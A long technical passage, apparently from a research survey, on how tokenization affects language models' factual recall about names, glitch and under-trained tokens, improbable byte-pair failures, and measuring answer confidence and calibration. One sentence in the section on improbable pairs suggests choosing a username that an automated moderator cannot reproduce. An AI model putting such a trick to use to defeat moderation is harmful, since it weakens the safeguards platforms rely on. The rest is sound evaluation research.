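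Feucht and colleagues looked for traces of this process in Llama 2 and Llama 3. They trained probes to identify, from the model's vector at a given position, the token there and the tokens just before it. They then tested the probes on factual prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 of them for Llama 2. At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. Accuracy also dropped at the last token of ordinary words that had been split, but not at other positions. Feucht and colleagues call this effect erasure and suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole, so that the vector for "Wars" comes to represent *Star Wars*.

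Erasure shows that the model discards information about the pieces, but not what replaces it. The experiment covered only names the model had learned, so it does not show whether unlearned names fail at this step. Erasure is also not a practical test of whether a model has learned a name. When Feucht and colleagues used it to list the units Llama 2 treats as wholes, they recovered less than 2% of the split words in their texts.

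### Misleading pieces

A model can misread a name when one of the pieces it is split into has a strong meaning of its own. *What's in a Name?* (2020) describes swapping names in sentences to test BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills gaps in text. BERT's tokenizer splits "Tobey" into To-bey and "Injuin" into In-juin, so both names begin with a common preposition. In one sentence, a grammar corrector based on BERT deleted "Injuin" from "Injuin Joe", probably because it treated "In" as a superfluous word.

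A token in a rare name can also be part of a better-known name. If a tokenizer split the surname "Jordanova" into "Jordan" and "ova", the first token would be one that appeared in training mostly in texts about a country and a basketball player. The second token should rule out those meanings, but a model trained on few examples of the full name has had little chance to learn this. This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for such mix-ups is isolated examples.

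The pieces of a split name can also give useful hints, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Broken Words, Broken Performance*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) asked four models which country the Raysko Praskalo waterfall is in. Two of the tokenizers split the name into Rays-ko Pr-ask-alo. The models answered Slovenia, Russia, Serbia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which are all wrong but, like Bulgaria, the correct answer, have a Slavic language. The models had apparently recognized the kind of name and guessed. A reader is less likely to question such an answer than a random one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also notes that a model that begins its answer with a wrong token tends to continue in the same direction.

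### Rare names are both split and unfamiliar

All four models correctly placed Helsinki in Finland, although two of them received the name split into pieces, as Hels-ink-i and H-els-ink-i. Far more texts mention Helsinki than Raysko Praskalo, which is the obvious difference between the two names.

Byte-pair encoding tends to give frequent strings their own tokens, so a name that the tokenizer splits is usually also rare in the model's training data. If a model does worse on split names, the cause could be either the splitting or the rarity.

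How often a fact appears in the training data strongly affects whether a model recalls it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) studied OLMo, a model with published training data, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in that data and the probability that the model recalled it correctly. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often the training text mentions an entity from how often it uses a particular form of the entity's name. In Pythia-12B, whose training data is also published, accuracy rose with both, and more strongly with the frequency of the entity.

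An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, found that the first names of white people and of men in the United States were more likely than others to be single tokens in BERT. They also tested a BERT model on multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. For each of 686 names, they measured how often wrong answers containing a particular word misled the model. For example, wrong answers containing "violent" misled it in 183 of 5,457 cases when the person in the question was called Nichelle.

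Single-token and multi-token names produced different patterns of such errors. A simple classifier could almost always distinguish the two kinds of name by these patterns, even among names of the same race and gender. The number of tokens, or something closely associated with it, therefore influenced the model. However, An and Rudinger did not match the names on frequency, and the results were weaker for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The questions also tested social reasoning rather than factual knowledge.

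### Measured effects of splitting

*Broken Words, Broken Performance* has the broadest measurements. Pawar and colleagues tested four open models with up to 8 billion parameters on seven tasks: classifying questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, answering geography questions from memory, finding names in text, solving math problems and writing code. They calculated a penalty for every word that the tokenizer had split. The most successful version was

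penalty = (weight / k) × Σ (1 − P)

where k is the number of tokens in the word, P is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the preceding text, and the sum runs over the word's tokens. The weight is 2 for common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for all other words, including names. For a name in three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the penalty is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.47.

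Pawar and colleagues then compared the inputs that a model got wrong with those it got right. The inputs it got wrong had significantly higher maximum penalties in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Counting split words instead gave a significant result in 12.

These results are weak evidence that splitting causes errors. The penalty depends on how improbable each token is to the model, and an unfamiliar name is improbable however the tokenizer splits it. The penalty also gives names a low weight, which makes it a poor measure of problems with names. In the waterfall question, the highest penalty for Microsoft's Phi model was 1.72. A name cannot score above 1, so this figure presumably comes from "waterfall", which Phi's tokenizer splits into "water" and "fall".

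Of the seven tasks, the geography questions come closest to testing rare names. In three of the models, the questions answered incorrectly contained more split words, but in Llama 3 the questions answered correctly did. The main results are p-values, which show how easily chance could produce a difference but not how large it is. Pawar and colleagues call bad tokenization a weak cause among many.

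Two older studies of BERT found small effects or none. *What's in a Name?* found no significant difference in grammar-correction accuracy between names of one token, two tokens, and three or more. In *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021) had BERT complete sentences such as "balloons are ___" for 509 nouns. Splitting a noun into several tokens had a significant effect with only 4 of 11 sentence patterns. The association was at most 0.14 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). With the pattern that showed the strongest effect, 30.6% of the nouns without a correct completion were split, compared with 28.2% of all the nouns.

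BERT may not be a good guide to current assistants, though. It reads a sentence in both directions, so its vector for the first piece of a name can include information from the later pieces, which isn't possible in a model that reads only from left to right.

The cutoff experiment by Lesci and colleagues comes closest to holding frequency constant. Giving a string its own token made the string more probable and its probability much more stable across contexts. But they measured the probability of strings, not the accuracy of answers. No published study appears to compare how many facts a model gets right about names that are equally frequent but split into tokens differently.

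### A test with matched pairs

Such a study would need pairs of names that are segmented differently but are otherwise as similar as possible. It would work best with a model like OLMo or Pythia, because the evaluator can count how often each name appears in the training data.

| Property to match | Reason | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the entity | Models know more about entities they have met often. | Link mentions in the training data to entities, as in LMEnt. |
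| Occurrences of the exact name | A famous person can have a rarely used name. | Search the training data with a tool such as Infini-gram. |
| Occurrences of the name near the answer | A common name may seldom appear with the fact in question. | Count passages that contain both. |
| Language, type and length of the name | A name can give away its country, as Raysko Praskalo partly did. | Pair villages with villages and surnames with surnames. |
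| Frequency of the answer | Models may guess common answers. | Choose pairs with the same answer or equally common ones. |

*LMEnt* (2025), a collection of tools and models for tracing knowledge back to the training data, distinguishes explicit mentions such as "Donald Trump" from indirect ones such as "the 47th president" or "he". Its results suggest that the kind of mention affects what a model learns, so two entities with the same number of mentions may not be equally familiar to the model.

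The main difficulty is finding rare names that are single tokens. The best place to look is in models that use a tokenizer from another project, because a name may have been common in the text used to train the tokenizer but rare in the model's own training text. If there are still too few pairs, the evaluator can compare names split into two tokens with names split into four.

Each pair needs the same questions in the same words. Suppose that 400 pairs give these results:

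| | Less-split name right | Less-split name wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **More-split name right** | 210 | 30 |
| **More-split name wrong** | 50 | 110 |

The model is right on 65% of the less-split names and 60% of the more-split ones. This 5-point gap comes entirely from the 80 pairs with different outcomes and has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points. For comparison, the evaluator can run a second set of pairs in which both names are split equally but one is ten times as frequent. If that gap is 25 points, splitting is a minor cause compared with frequency.

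Every question should be asked both with and without a short passage that states the answer. A model that fails only without the passage lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it, whereas one that fails even with the passage has trouble handling the name itself. Frequency may matter less when the facts are in the prompt. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in documents with fictitious ones and tested OLMo-3-7B-Think on questions about the text. The average frequency of the original names did not clearly predict how much accuracy fell.

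### How a vocabulary acquires tokens that the model barely knows

The tokens in a split name also appear elsewhere in the model's training text, but an under-trained token appears there too rarely for the model to learn a reliable meaning for it. Under-trained tokens exist because developers usually build the tokenizer from a separate, smaller sample of text. A string that is frequent in this sample gets its own token, even if it hardly occurs in the training text.

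A single document can be enough to add an odd token to a tokenizer's vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several such tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, to their sources. The token "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for eastern Swiss German, came from a single file of solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect. Several other tokens came from a document that repeated a long piece of Latin filler text to show how long Java variable names can be. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) shows that researchers can even use rare tokens to determine whether a certain dataset was part of a tokenizer's training sample.

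Byte-pair encoding also keeps every intermediate token, even after a later merge has absorbed nearly all its occurrences. GPT-2's vocabulary contains the username "TheNitromeFan" and the fragment "TheNitrome", which the tokenizer produces only when "Fan" does not follow.

These tokens, which many researchers call glitch tokens, became widely known in 2023 through Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins's work on "SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in the GPT-2 vocabulary. OpenAI's models could not repeat it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model with the same vocabulary, returned "Distribute" instead.

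Li and colleagues give another example in which a single space changed the model's answer. When they asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome with a space before the name, the tokenizer produced Nit-rome and the model answered properly. Without the space, the question contained the token "TheNitrome", and the model wrote about curry dishes.

Whether a token is under-trained depends on the model as well as the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed "SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text. They did not confirm it as under-trained in GPT-2 itself.

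### Searching a vocabulary

Asking a model to repeat every token in a large vocabulary is slow, so Land and Bartolo first used the tokens' vectors to look for those that might be barely trained. Training changes a token's input vector mainly when the token occurs in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's values slightly at every training step. The vector of a token that never occurs then shrinks toward zero, so a short vector is a sign that the model has learned little about the token.

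This does not work for models that use one table of vectors for both reading and writing. Whenever such a model predicts a token, training also adjusts the vectors of all the tokens that were not correct. Tokens that are never correct drift in a common direction. Land and Bartolo therefore averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, and measured

distance = 1 − cos(token's vector, average vector of unused tokens)

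where cos is the cosine similarity. A small distance marks a token as suspicious.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts designed to make the model repeat the token. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. For OLMo v1.7, they also tested the rest of the vocabulary. The full search of 49,575 tokens found 191 under-trained ones, 175 of which were in the top 2%. The indicators also correlated closely with how often each token occurred in OLMo's training data.

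| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
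| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo use the same tokenizer, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the text used to build the tokenizer. GPT-NeoX has 10 confirmed under-trained tokens and OLMo has 178, which supports the idea that such tokens come from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. The count for Qwen is probably too low, since 83% of the tested tokens failed and there are likely to be more beyond the top 2%.

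#### The count of 7,895

Li and colleagues report a much larger number, 7,895 glitch tokens in seven models with three tokenizers. They asked each model to repeat every token, spell it with hyphens and give its length in characters. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks.

This definition includes many ordinary letter errors, such as Llama 2 7B giving the length of "Bitmap" as 7. GPT-3.5 repeated the fragment "romatic" as "romantic", as if correcting a typo, and GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word. By this definition, glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three widely used datasets. Tokens that common can hardly have been rare in the training data. The 7,895 tokens are therefore strings that at least one model handled badly, and only some of them are under-trained.

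The study is also limited as evidence about confidence, because the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the prompt, beginning with "Of course!". GPT-3.5 repeated "davidjl" as "justice", and GPT-4 spelled "akeFromNib" as "i-b-e-r-g-e-n", but the assured tone of these errors came from the prompt.

#### Searching by uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, searched ten open models without relying on typical features of the vectors. They looked for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write when it has to repeat them. Their measure is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

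H = −Σ P log P

which is 0 when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. They confirmed a token only if the model failed to repeat it with three different prompts. On average, 612 of the first 1,000 candidates passed this stricter test.

Many failures on under-trained tokens therefore come with low probabilities. A system that monitors probabilities could catch these failures, but someone who sees only the text gets no such warning. The method cannot show how many failures come with higher probabilities, because it looks for uncertain cases first. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o replaced some of these tokens with other text and then could not tell the input from their own wrong copy.

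### Newer vocabularies

Newer vocabularies still contain under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo found some in GPT-4o's vocabulary that seem to come from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. Another token made the model end its answer. Wu and colleagues confirmed such tokens in the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, all released in 2024.

For 2025 and 2026, the evidence is less direct. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) still treats under-trained tokens as a risk and says that developers seldom identify them. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, documents a related defect in three tokenizers that its researchers trained on English text. These tokenizers could not represent every possible byte because some bytes had not occurred in the sample. Neither source reports how many under-trained tokens a recent commercial model has.

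An old list of such tokens is a useful start for testing a newer model with the same vocabulary, but it can't replace a new test, because the model may have learned some of those tokens or its training data may have left out others. An evaluator can repeat Land and Bartolo's search on an open model, but repetition tests are the main option for a closed one. These tests can work without the exact vocabulary. Land and Bartolo took candidates from the published tokenizer for Claude 2 and confirmed some of them in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to affect the Claude 3 models, which apparently use a different tokenizer.

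### Incomplete tokens and improbable pairs

A tokenizer can also cause failures with well-trained tokens. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, and most Chinese and Japanese characters take three. Byte-pair encoding merges bytes without regard to character boundaries, so a token may end in the middle of a character. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) counted 1,224 of these incomplete tokens in Llama 3.1.

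An incomplete token makes sense only next to another token that supplies the missing bytes. The Japanese character ミ, for example, consists of the bytes E3, 83 and 9F. In the string サーミ能, the tokenizer puts the first two bytes in one token with サー and the third in the next token with 能. The model may have to identify ミ from two tokens that never appeared together in its training data.

Jang and colleagues built up to 100 such improbable pairs for each of five models, mixing writing systems in ways that rarely occur in normal text. To rule out under-trained tokens, they used only tokens from the better-trained half of the vocabulary, as judged by Land and Bartolo's indicators. Each model had to repeat each phrase in four prompts, and a phrase counted as a failure only if the model got it wrong in all four. For comparison, they built pairs of complete tokens with a similar amount of training.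 They also retokenized the improbable phrases so that every character stayed whole.

| Model | Improbable pairs | Pairs of complete tokens | Improbable pairs, characters kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

In Llama 3.1, splitting the same text into different tokens removed 90% of the failures. This is strong evidence that tokenization caused them, especially since the tokenizer never produces the new segmentation and the model usually had more tokens to reproduce. Command-R is an exception that the researchers could not explain. Its vocabulary is about twice the size of most of the other models' vocabularies.

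The experiment measured copying, not knowledge. Jang and colleagues sometimes saw models confidently explain phrases that probably have no meaning, but they could not evaluate this systematically. The phrases are also artificial, and few users will type one by accident. They matter more when a model must reproduce arbitrary strings, such as variable names or database entries. Someone could also choose a username that an automated moderator cannot write, which would make it harder to act against the account.

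### Finding the cause of an error with a name

When a model gives a wrong answer about a name, four short tests in separate conversations can narrow down the cause.

| Test | The model does not know the fact | The pieces mislead the model | Under-trained token or improbable pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Answer from a passage that states the fact | right | may be wrong | may be wrong |
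| Repeat the name exactly | right | usually right | wrong |
| Repeat the name with a hyphen or space that changes its tokens | right | usually right | usually right |

If the tokenizer is public, the evaluator should run it on both versions of the name to check that the added character changes the tokens in question. It also helps to include a few invented names of similar length made of common tokens, because a model that fails to repeat those too may be correcting unusual spellings, as GPT-3.5 did with "romatic". The model will probably repeat most rare names correctly and answer correctly from the passage. In those cases the error is a gap in its knowledge, and the evaluator should not report it as a tokenization error merely because the tokenizer split the name.

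## Measuring confidence when an answer spans several tokens

Unlike a name that the tokenizer keeps whole, which has one probability, a name split into five tokens has five, and an evaluator has to combine them to measure the model's confidence in the name. The usual methods give very different results, and a common one makes a name look more certain just because the tokenizer split it.

### Products and averages

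The simplest measure is the sequence probability:

sequence probability = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here T is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the model gave to a token after reading the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. No factor is above 1, so the product tends to fall as answers get longer. Many studies correct for this by taking the T-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

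length-normalized probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Suppose a model answers a question with a five-token name. Its probability is spread over several possible names, so the first token has a probability of only 0.30. That token largely determines the rest of the name, so the other four have a probability of 0.99 each. The product of the five probabilities is 0.30 × 0.99⁴ = 0.29, and their geometric mean is 0.78. If the name were a single token with a probability of 0.30, both measures would be 0.30.

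The table extends the example to other lengths. The last column shows how probable the first token must be for the geometric mean to reach 0.95, a threshold that some studies use for confident answers.

| Tokens in the name | Product | Geometric mean | First token needed for a geometric mean of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
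| 5 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The model is about equally unsure in every row, but the geometric mean rises from 0.30 to 0.85. A five-token name passes the 0.95 threshold even when its first token has a probability of about 0.81, which leaves nearly a one-in-five chance for other names. In a test with matched pairs of names, the geometric mean would be higher for the names split into more tokens, even if the model was equally unsure of both.

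The ordinary average of the five probabilities is 0.85, even higher than the geometric mean, and *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) warns that this measure can be overconfident. The lowest of the five, 0.30, is the right figure here. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a study of confidence in generated code, includes the minimum among its measures because a single doubtful token may reveal an unreliable answer. In a full sentence, however, the lowest probability may come from a choice of wording, such as "It's" instead of "The".

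The product of the token probabilities has the clear advantage of being the probability of an event, the model generating that sequence of tokens. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) points out that the geometric mean is not the probability of any event. An earlier version of that toolkit used a per-token average, but the current one multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer and of a marker that ends it.

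The end marker matters because one answer can be the beginning of another. If a tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, the probability of "2" includes cases where the model would go on to write "20". Including the end marker separates the two answers. The same applies to names such as George Washington and George Washington Carver.

Correcting for length can also discard useful information, since a long answer may itself be a sign of error. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 measures of uncertainty on sets of questions. Answer length alone was among the three best measures in 31% of the comparisons. Perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, was among the three best in 12.5%.

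### The token that decides the answer

In the five-token example, all the uncertainty is at the first token, and the others only complete the name. A good practical rule is to record the probability at the token that decides the answer, where the model could still have given a different one. Here that probability is 0.30, however many tokens follow.

The deciding token is often, but not always, the first. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. When asked for a short answer, these models began with the answer. Base models given the same prompt tended to write filler words first, which moved the decision to a later token.

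Even in a short answer, several names may share the first token. Yeom and colleagues looked at wrong answers in which the model had given a probability of at least 0.2 to first tokens that fit the correct answer. These made up 16% to 47% of the errors, with the highest shares in the largest models. In about 80% of them, the model's first token fit the correct answer and the error came later in the name, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is little evidence that the model is confident about the surname, so the second token's probability is the one to record.

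In the other 20%, the model chose a first token that did not fit. One cause is that the correct answer can begin in several ways. In an example about Saint Basil's Cathedral, a model gave the first tokens of accepted names a total probability of 0.50, mainly from "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). It output "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because that token had a higher probability (0.312) than any one of them. An evaluator who recorded only the 0.244 for "Saint" would underestimate the model's confidence in the correct answer by about half.

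This splitting was greatest in small models and base models. Large post-trained models usually put nearly all of the correct answer's probability on one token and still output a wrong token that was more probable.

To apply the rule, an evaluator has to save both the chosen token and its most probable alternatives at every position. The deciding token is the first at which a likely alternative leads to a different answer. The evaluator adds the probabilities of any alternatives that lead to the same answer to the chosen token's probability. If the answer can change at two points, for example at "Adam" or "John" and then at "Smith" or "Levine", the evaluator multiplies the probabilities from both. For a short name without introductory words, multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives nearly the same result and is easier to automate.

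The tokens a model ranks below its first choice can be hard to interpret. *The Alignment Paradox* examined confident errors by a Qwen model and found that 39.4% of the tokens ranked second to fifth were single characters such as B or S. The paper treats these as meaningless, but each could begin many names. Letting the model continue from one of these tokens shows which answer it leads to.

Picking the most uncertain token is an unreliable way to find the one that determines the answer. Yeom and colleagues examined 500 full-sentence answers and found that the token with the highest entropy was the deciding token in only 20% of them, and was within one token of it in 32%.

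The rule makes scores comparable between tokenizers, but it may not catch more errors. *The Alignment Paradox* tested this on answers whose token probabilities had a geometric mean of at least 0.95. Mistral-7B got 74.6% of these right. Dropping the 20% of answers with the lowest geometric mean raised its accuracy to 77.7%, and dropping the 20% with the least probable first token raised it to 77.5%. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding accuracies were 79.3% and 78.9%. However, these answers had already been selected by geometric mean, and the first token was not necessarily the deciding one.

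If a model reasons before answering, even the probability of the token that states the answer can be misleading. When the model spelled out "strawberry" and wrote that it saw one R, a wrong answer was almost certain before it wrote the final "two". *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) explains that the tokens of an answer can be highly probable after incorrect reasoning, while low probabilities earlier in the reasoning may signal the error. Reading the probabilities of the answer options before the reasoning begins does not help either, because, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes, the first token's probabilities do not measure confidence in the model's eventual answer. Sampling several complete responses and comparing their final answers avoids both problems.

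### Expected calibration error

Once every answer has a confidence score, the evaluator can check whether the scores match the model's accuracy. The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into M groups by confidence, usually ten groups that each cover a tenth of the scale, and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of answers in group m, N is the number of all answers, and the last two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The confidence can be any score between 0 and 1, including a stated percentage.

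For example, suppose that 200 answers fall into three groups:

| Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.095. It does not show that the model was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the third, because the formula ignores the direction of each gap. A table or graph of the groups is more informative than the ECE alone. The ECE also depends on how the evaluator groups the answers. Scoring rules avoid this dependence by scoring each answer separately.

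Any defect in the confidence score carries over to the ECE. Suppose a model gives 1,000 names like the five-token one in the example and is right 29% of the time. If confidence is the product of the token probabilities, it is also 0.29 and the ECE is 0. If confidence is their geometric mean, it is 0.78 and the ECE is 0.49, so the model appears overconfident only because of how confidence is measured.

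### Summing over segmentations

Because a text can have several segmentations, as "straw" does, its probability is the sum over all of them:

P(text) = Σ P(segmentation)

Evaluators normally calculate only the probability of an answer's standard segmentation into tokens, which can make the model look less confident than it is. The answer's full probability is the sum over all possible segmentations. Calculating that sum is impractical for long texts because the number of segmentations grows exponentially with length, so researchers estimate it by sampling segmentations and correcting for how likely their method was to pick each one.

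In *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, Cao and Rimell (2021) summed the probabilities of different tokenisations of the same text, using models they had trained on news. This made almost no difference on other news articles, but lowered perplexity by up to 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers.

In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) extended the test to the widely used models GPT-2 and BLOOM. Ignoring the other segmentations changed the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the text's probability, by at most 0.5% in most cases. The difference was 1.3% to 1.6% for Twitter posts, 1.3% for Basque and 2.0% for transcribed speeches in GPT-2. For a name with a probability of 0.288, a 0.5% change in the logarithm raises the probability only to 0.290.

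These averages hide larger effects on rare words. On Wikipedia text, Chirkova and colleagues' sampling method produced the standard segmentation more than 99.9% of the time for 90% of the words. For 0.7% of them, including "temnospondyls" and "brevirostrine", it did so less than half the time. If the standard segmentation accounts for only 40% of a word's total probability, a word measured at 0.20 has a true probability of 0.50.

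The usual shortcut is therefore safe for most text and least safe for long, rare words, including many of the names that tokenizers split. Both studies scored existing text with older base models, so the effect may differ in size in current assistants. An evaluator can measure it directly for a short answer, since a name of eight letters has at most 2⁷ = 128 segmentations and a program can score each of them.

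Cao and Rimell also found that a repeated word is much less probable if it is split into different tokens the second time. Models are good at repeating token sequences that appeared recently in the text. An evaluator who scores a candidate answer that also appears in the prompt should therefore check that both copies have the same tokens. Otherwise, a low probability caused by a missing space could be mistaken for uncertainty about the answer.

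### The space before an answer letter

Segmentation can affect measured confidence even when the answer is a single letter. Many multiple-choice tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The evaluator can put a space after the colon and look for "D", or omit the space and look for a single token made up of a space and "D". In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, these are separate tokens, numbered 35 and 423. The second option matches how the tokenizer normally splits the finished text.

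*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two methods in 15 open models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 fields. The table shows the ECE for nine of these models in percentage points.

| Model | ECE, separate space | ECE, joined space | Accuracy, separate space | Accuracy, joined space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.40 | 1.74 | 56.25% | 57.95% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 20.34 | 20.36 | 57.43% | 57.77% |
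| Mistral 7B | 1.40 | 0.51 | 60.17% | 60.28% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.83 | 11.98 | 59.70% | 60.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.58 | 0.50 | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.19 | 3.77 | 67.28% | 68.73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.47 | 1.16 | 76.16% | 76.64% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 3.91 | 4.87 | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.10 | 0.72 | 81.93% | 83.24% |

Tokenizing the space together with the answer letter raised accuracy in all 15 models, though by less than 2.5 points on this test. It also moved Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in the ranking. On another test, HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11%. Calibration usually improved as well, though it got slightly worse in three models. The expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemma 3 4B fell from 7.40 to 1.74.

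Both conditions used the same questions and models, so this is direct evidence that changing the segmentation can alter measured confidence. The remedy is to end the prompt without a space and read the probability of the letter together with the space before it. Numbered options avoid the problem in Llama 3.1 8B because its tokenizer always separates the space from the digit.

The table also shows that the instruction-tuned version of each model is worse calibrated than its base version, an effect that is larger than that of the space and unrelated to it. With the joined space, the ECE is 0.51 for Mistral 7B and 11.98 for its instruction-tuned version. Every answer here is one token long, so length normalization cannot explain the difference.

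### Confident errors after post-training

*The Alignment Paradox*, a paper from September 2026, measured the effect of post-training on answers to factual questions by comparing five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from the PopQA and TriviaQA collections. The models always chose the most probable token, and an answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The "wrong when confident" columns are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong confident answers.

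| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Increase | Wrong when confident, base | Wrong when confident, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 times | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 times | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 times | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
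| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 times | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 times | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training, partly because the post-trained models were confident more often, including when they were right. Their confident answers were also less reliable. In three of the five models, about a quarter were wrong, compared with less than 4% in the base versions. Most wrong answers still fell below the threshold, so a filter based on probability would reject them, along with many correct answers.

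Grading mistakes explain very little of this. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as wrong.

The exact factors are less certain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. A breakdown by question collection gives Mistral-7B 63 confident errors before post-training and 1,630 after, a 26-fold increase instead of 14-fold. For Qwen3-8B, the same breakdown implies a 10-fold increase instead of 35-fold. Accuracy fell after post-training in the main table but rose in the breakdown. Confident errors increased at least tenfold in every version of the figures.

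The prompt format also contributed. When the post-trained models received a plain question followed by "A:" instead of their usual chat format, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 in Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 in Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 in Llama-3-8B. The paper attributes most of the effect to changes in the models themselves, but removing the chat format eliminated more than half of the added errors in the Qwen and Llama models.

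Another weakness is that the geometric mean favors answers with many tokens. The paper's own derivation assumes that all tokens after the first are nearly certain, so the score is roughly the first token's probability raised to the power 1/T, where T is the number of tokens. A five-token answer can then score 0.95 when its first token has a probability of 0.77.

Longer answers can also score lower if the model could easily have worded them differently. At a threshold of 0.95, a version of Mistral-7B that had learned from example conversations to answer in full sentences made only 13 confident errors, compared with 186 for its base model. At a threshold of 0.80, it made 1,473, compared with 1,341 for the base model. Its low count at 0.95 was therefore due more to how it worded its answers than to caution.

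The best evidence that the increase is real comes from a series of Llama-3.1-8B models whose answers averaged about three tokens at every stage of post-training.

| Stage | Confident errors | Entropy at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 3.63 |
| After training on example answers | 258 | 2.82 |
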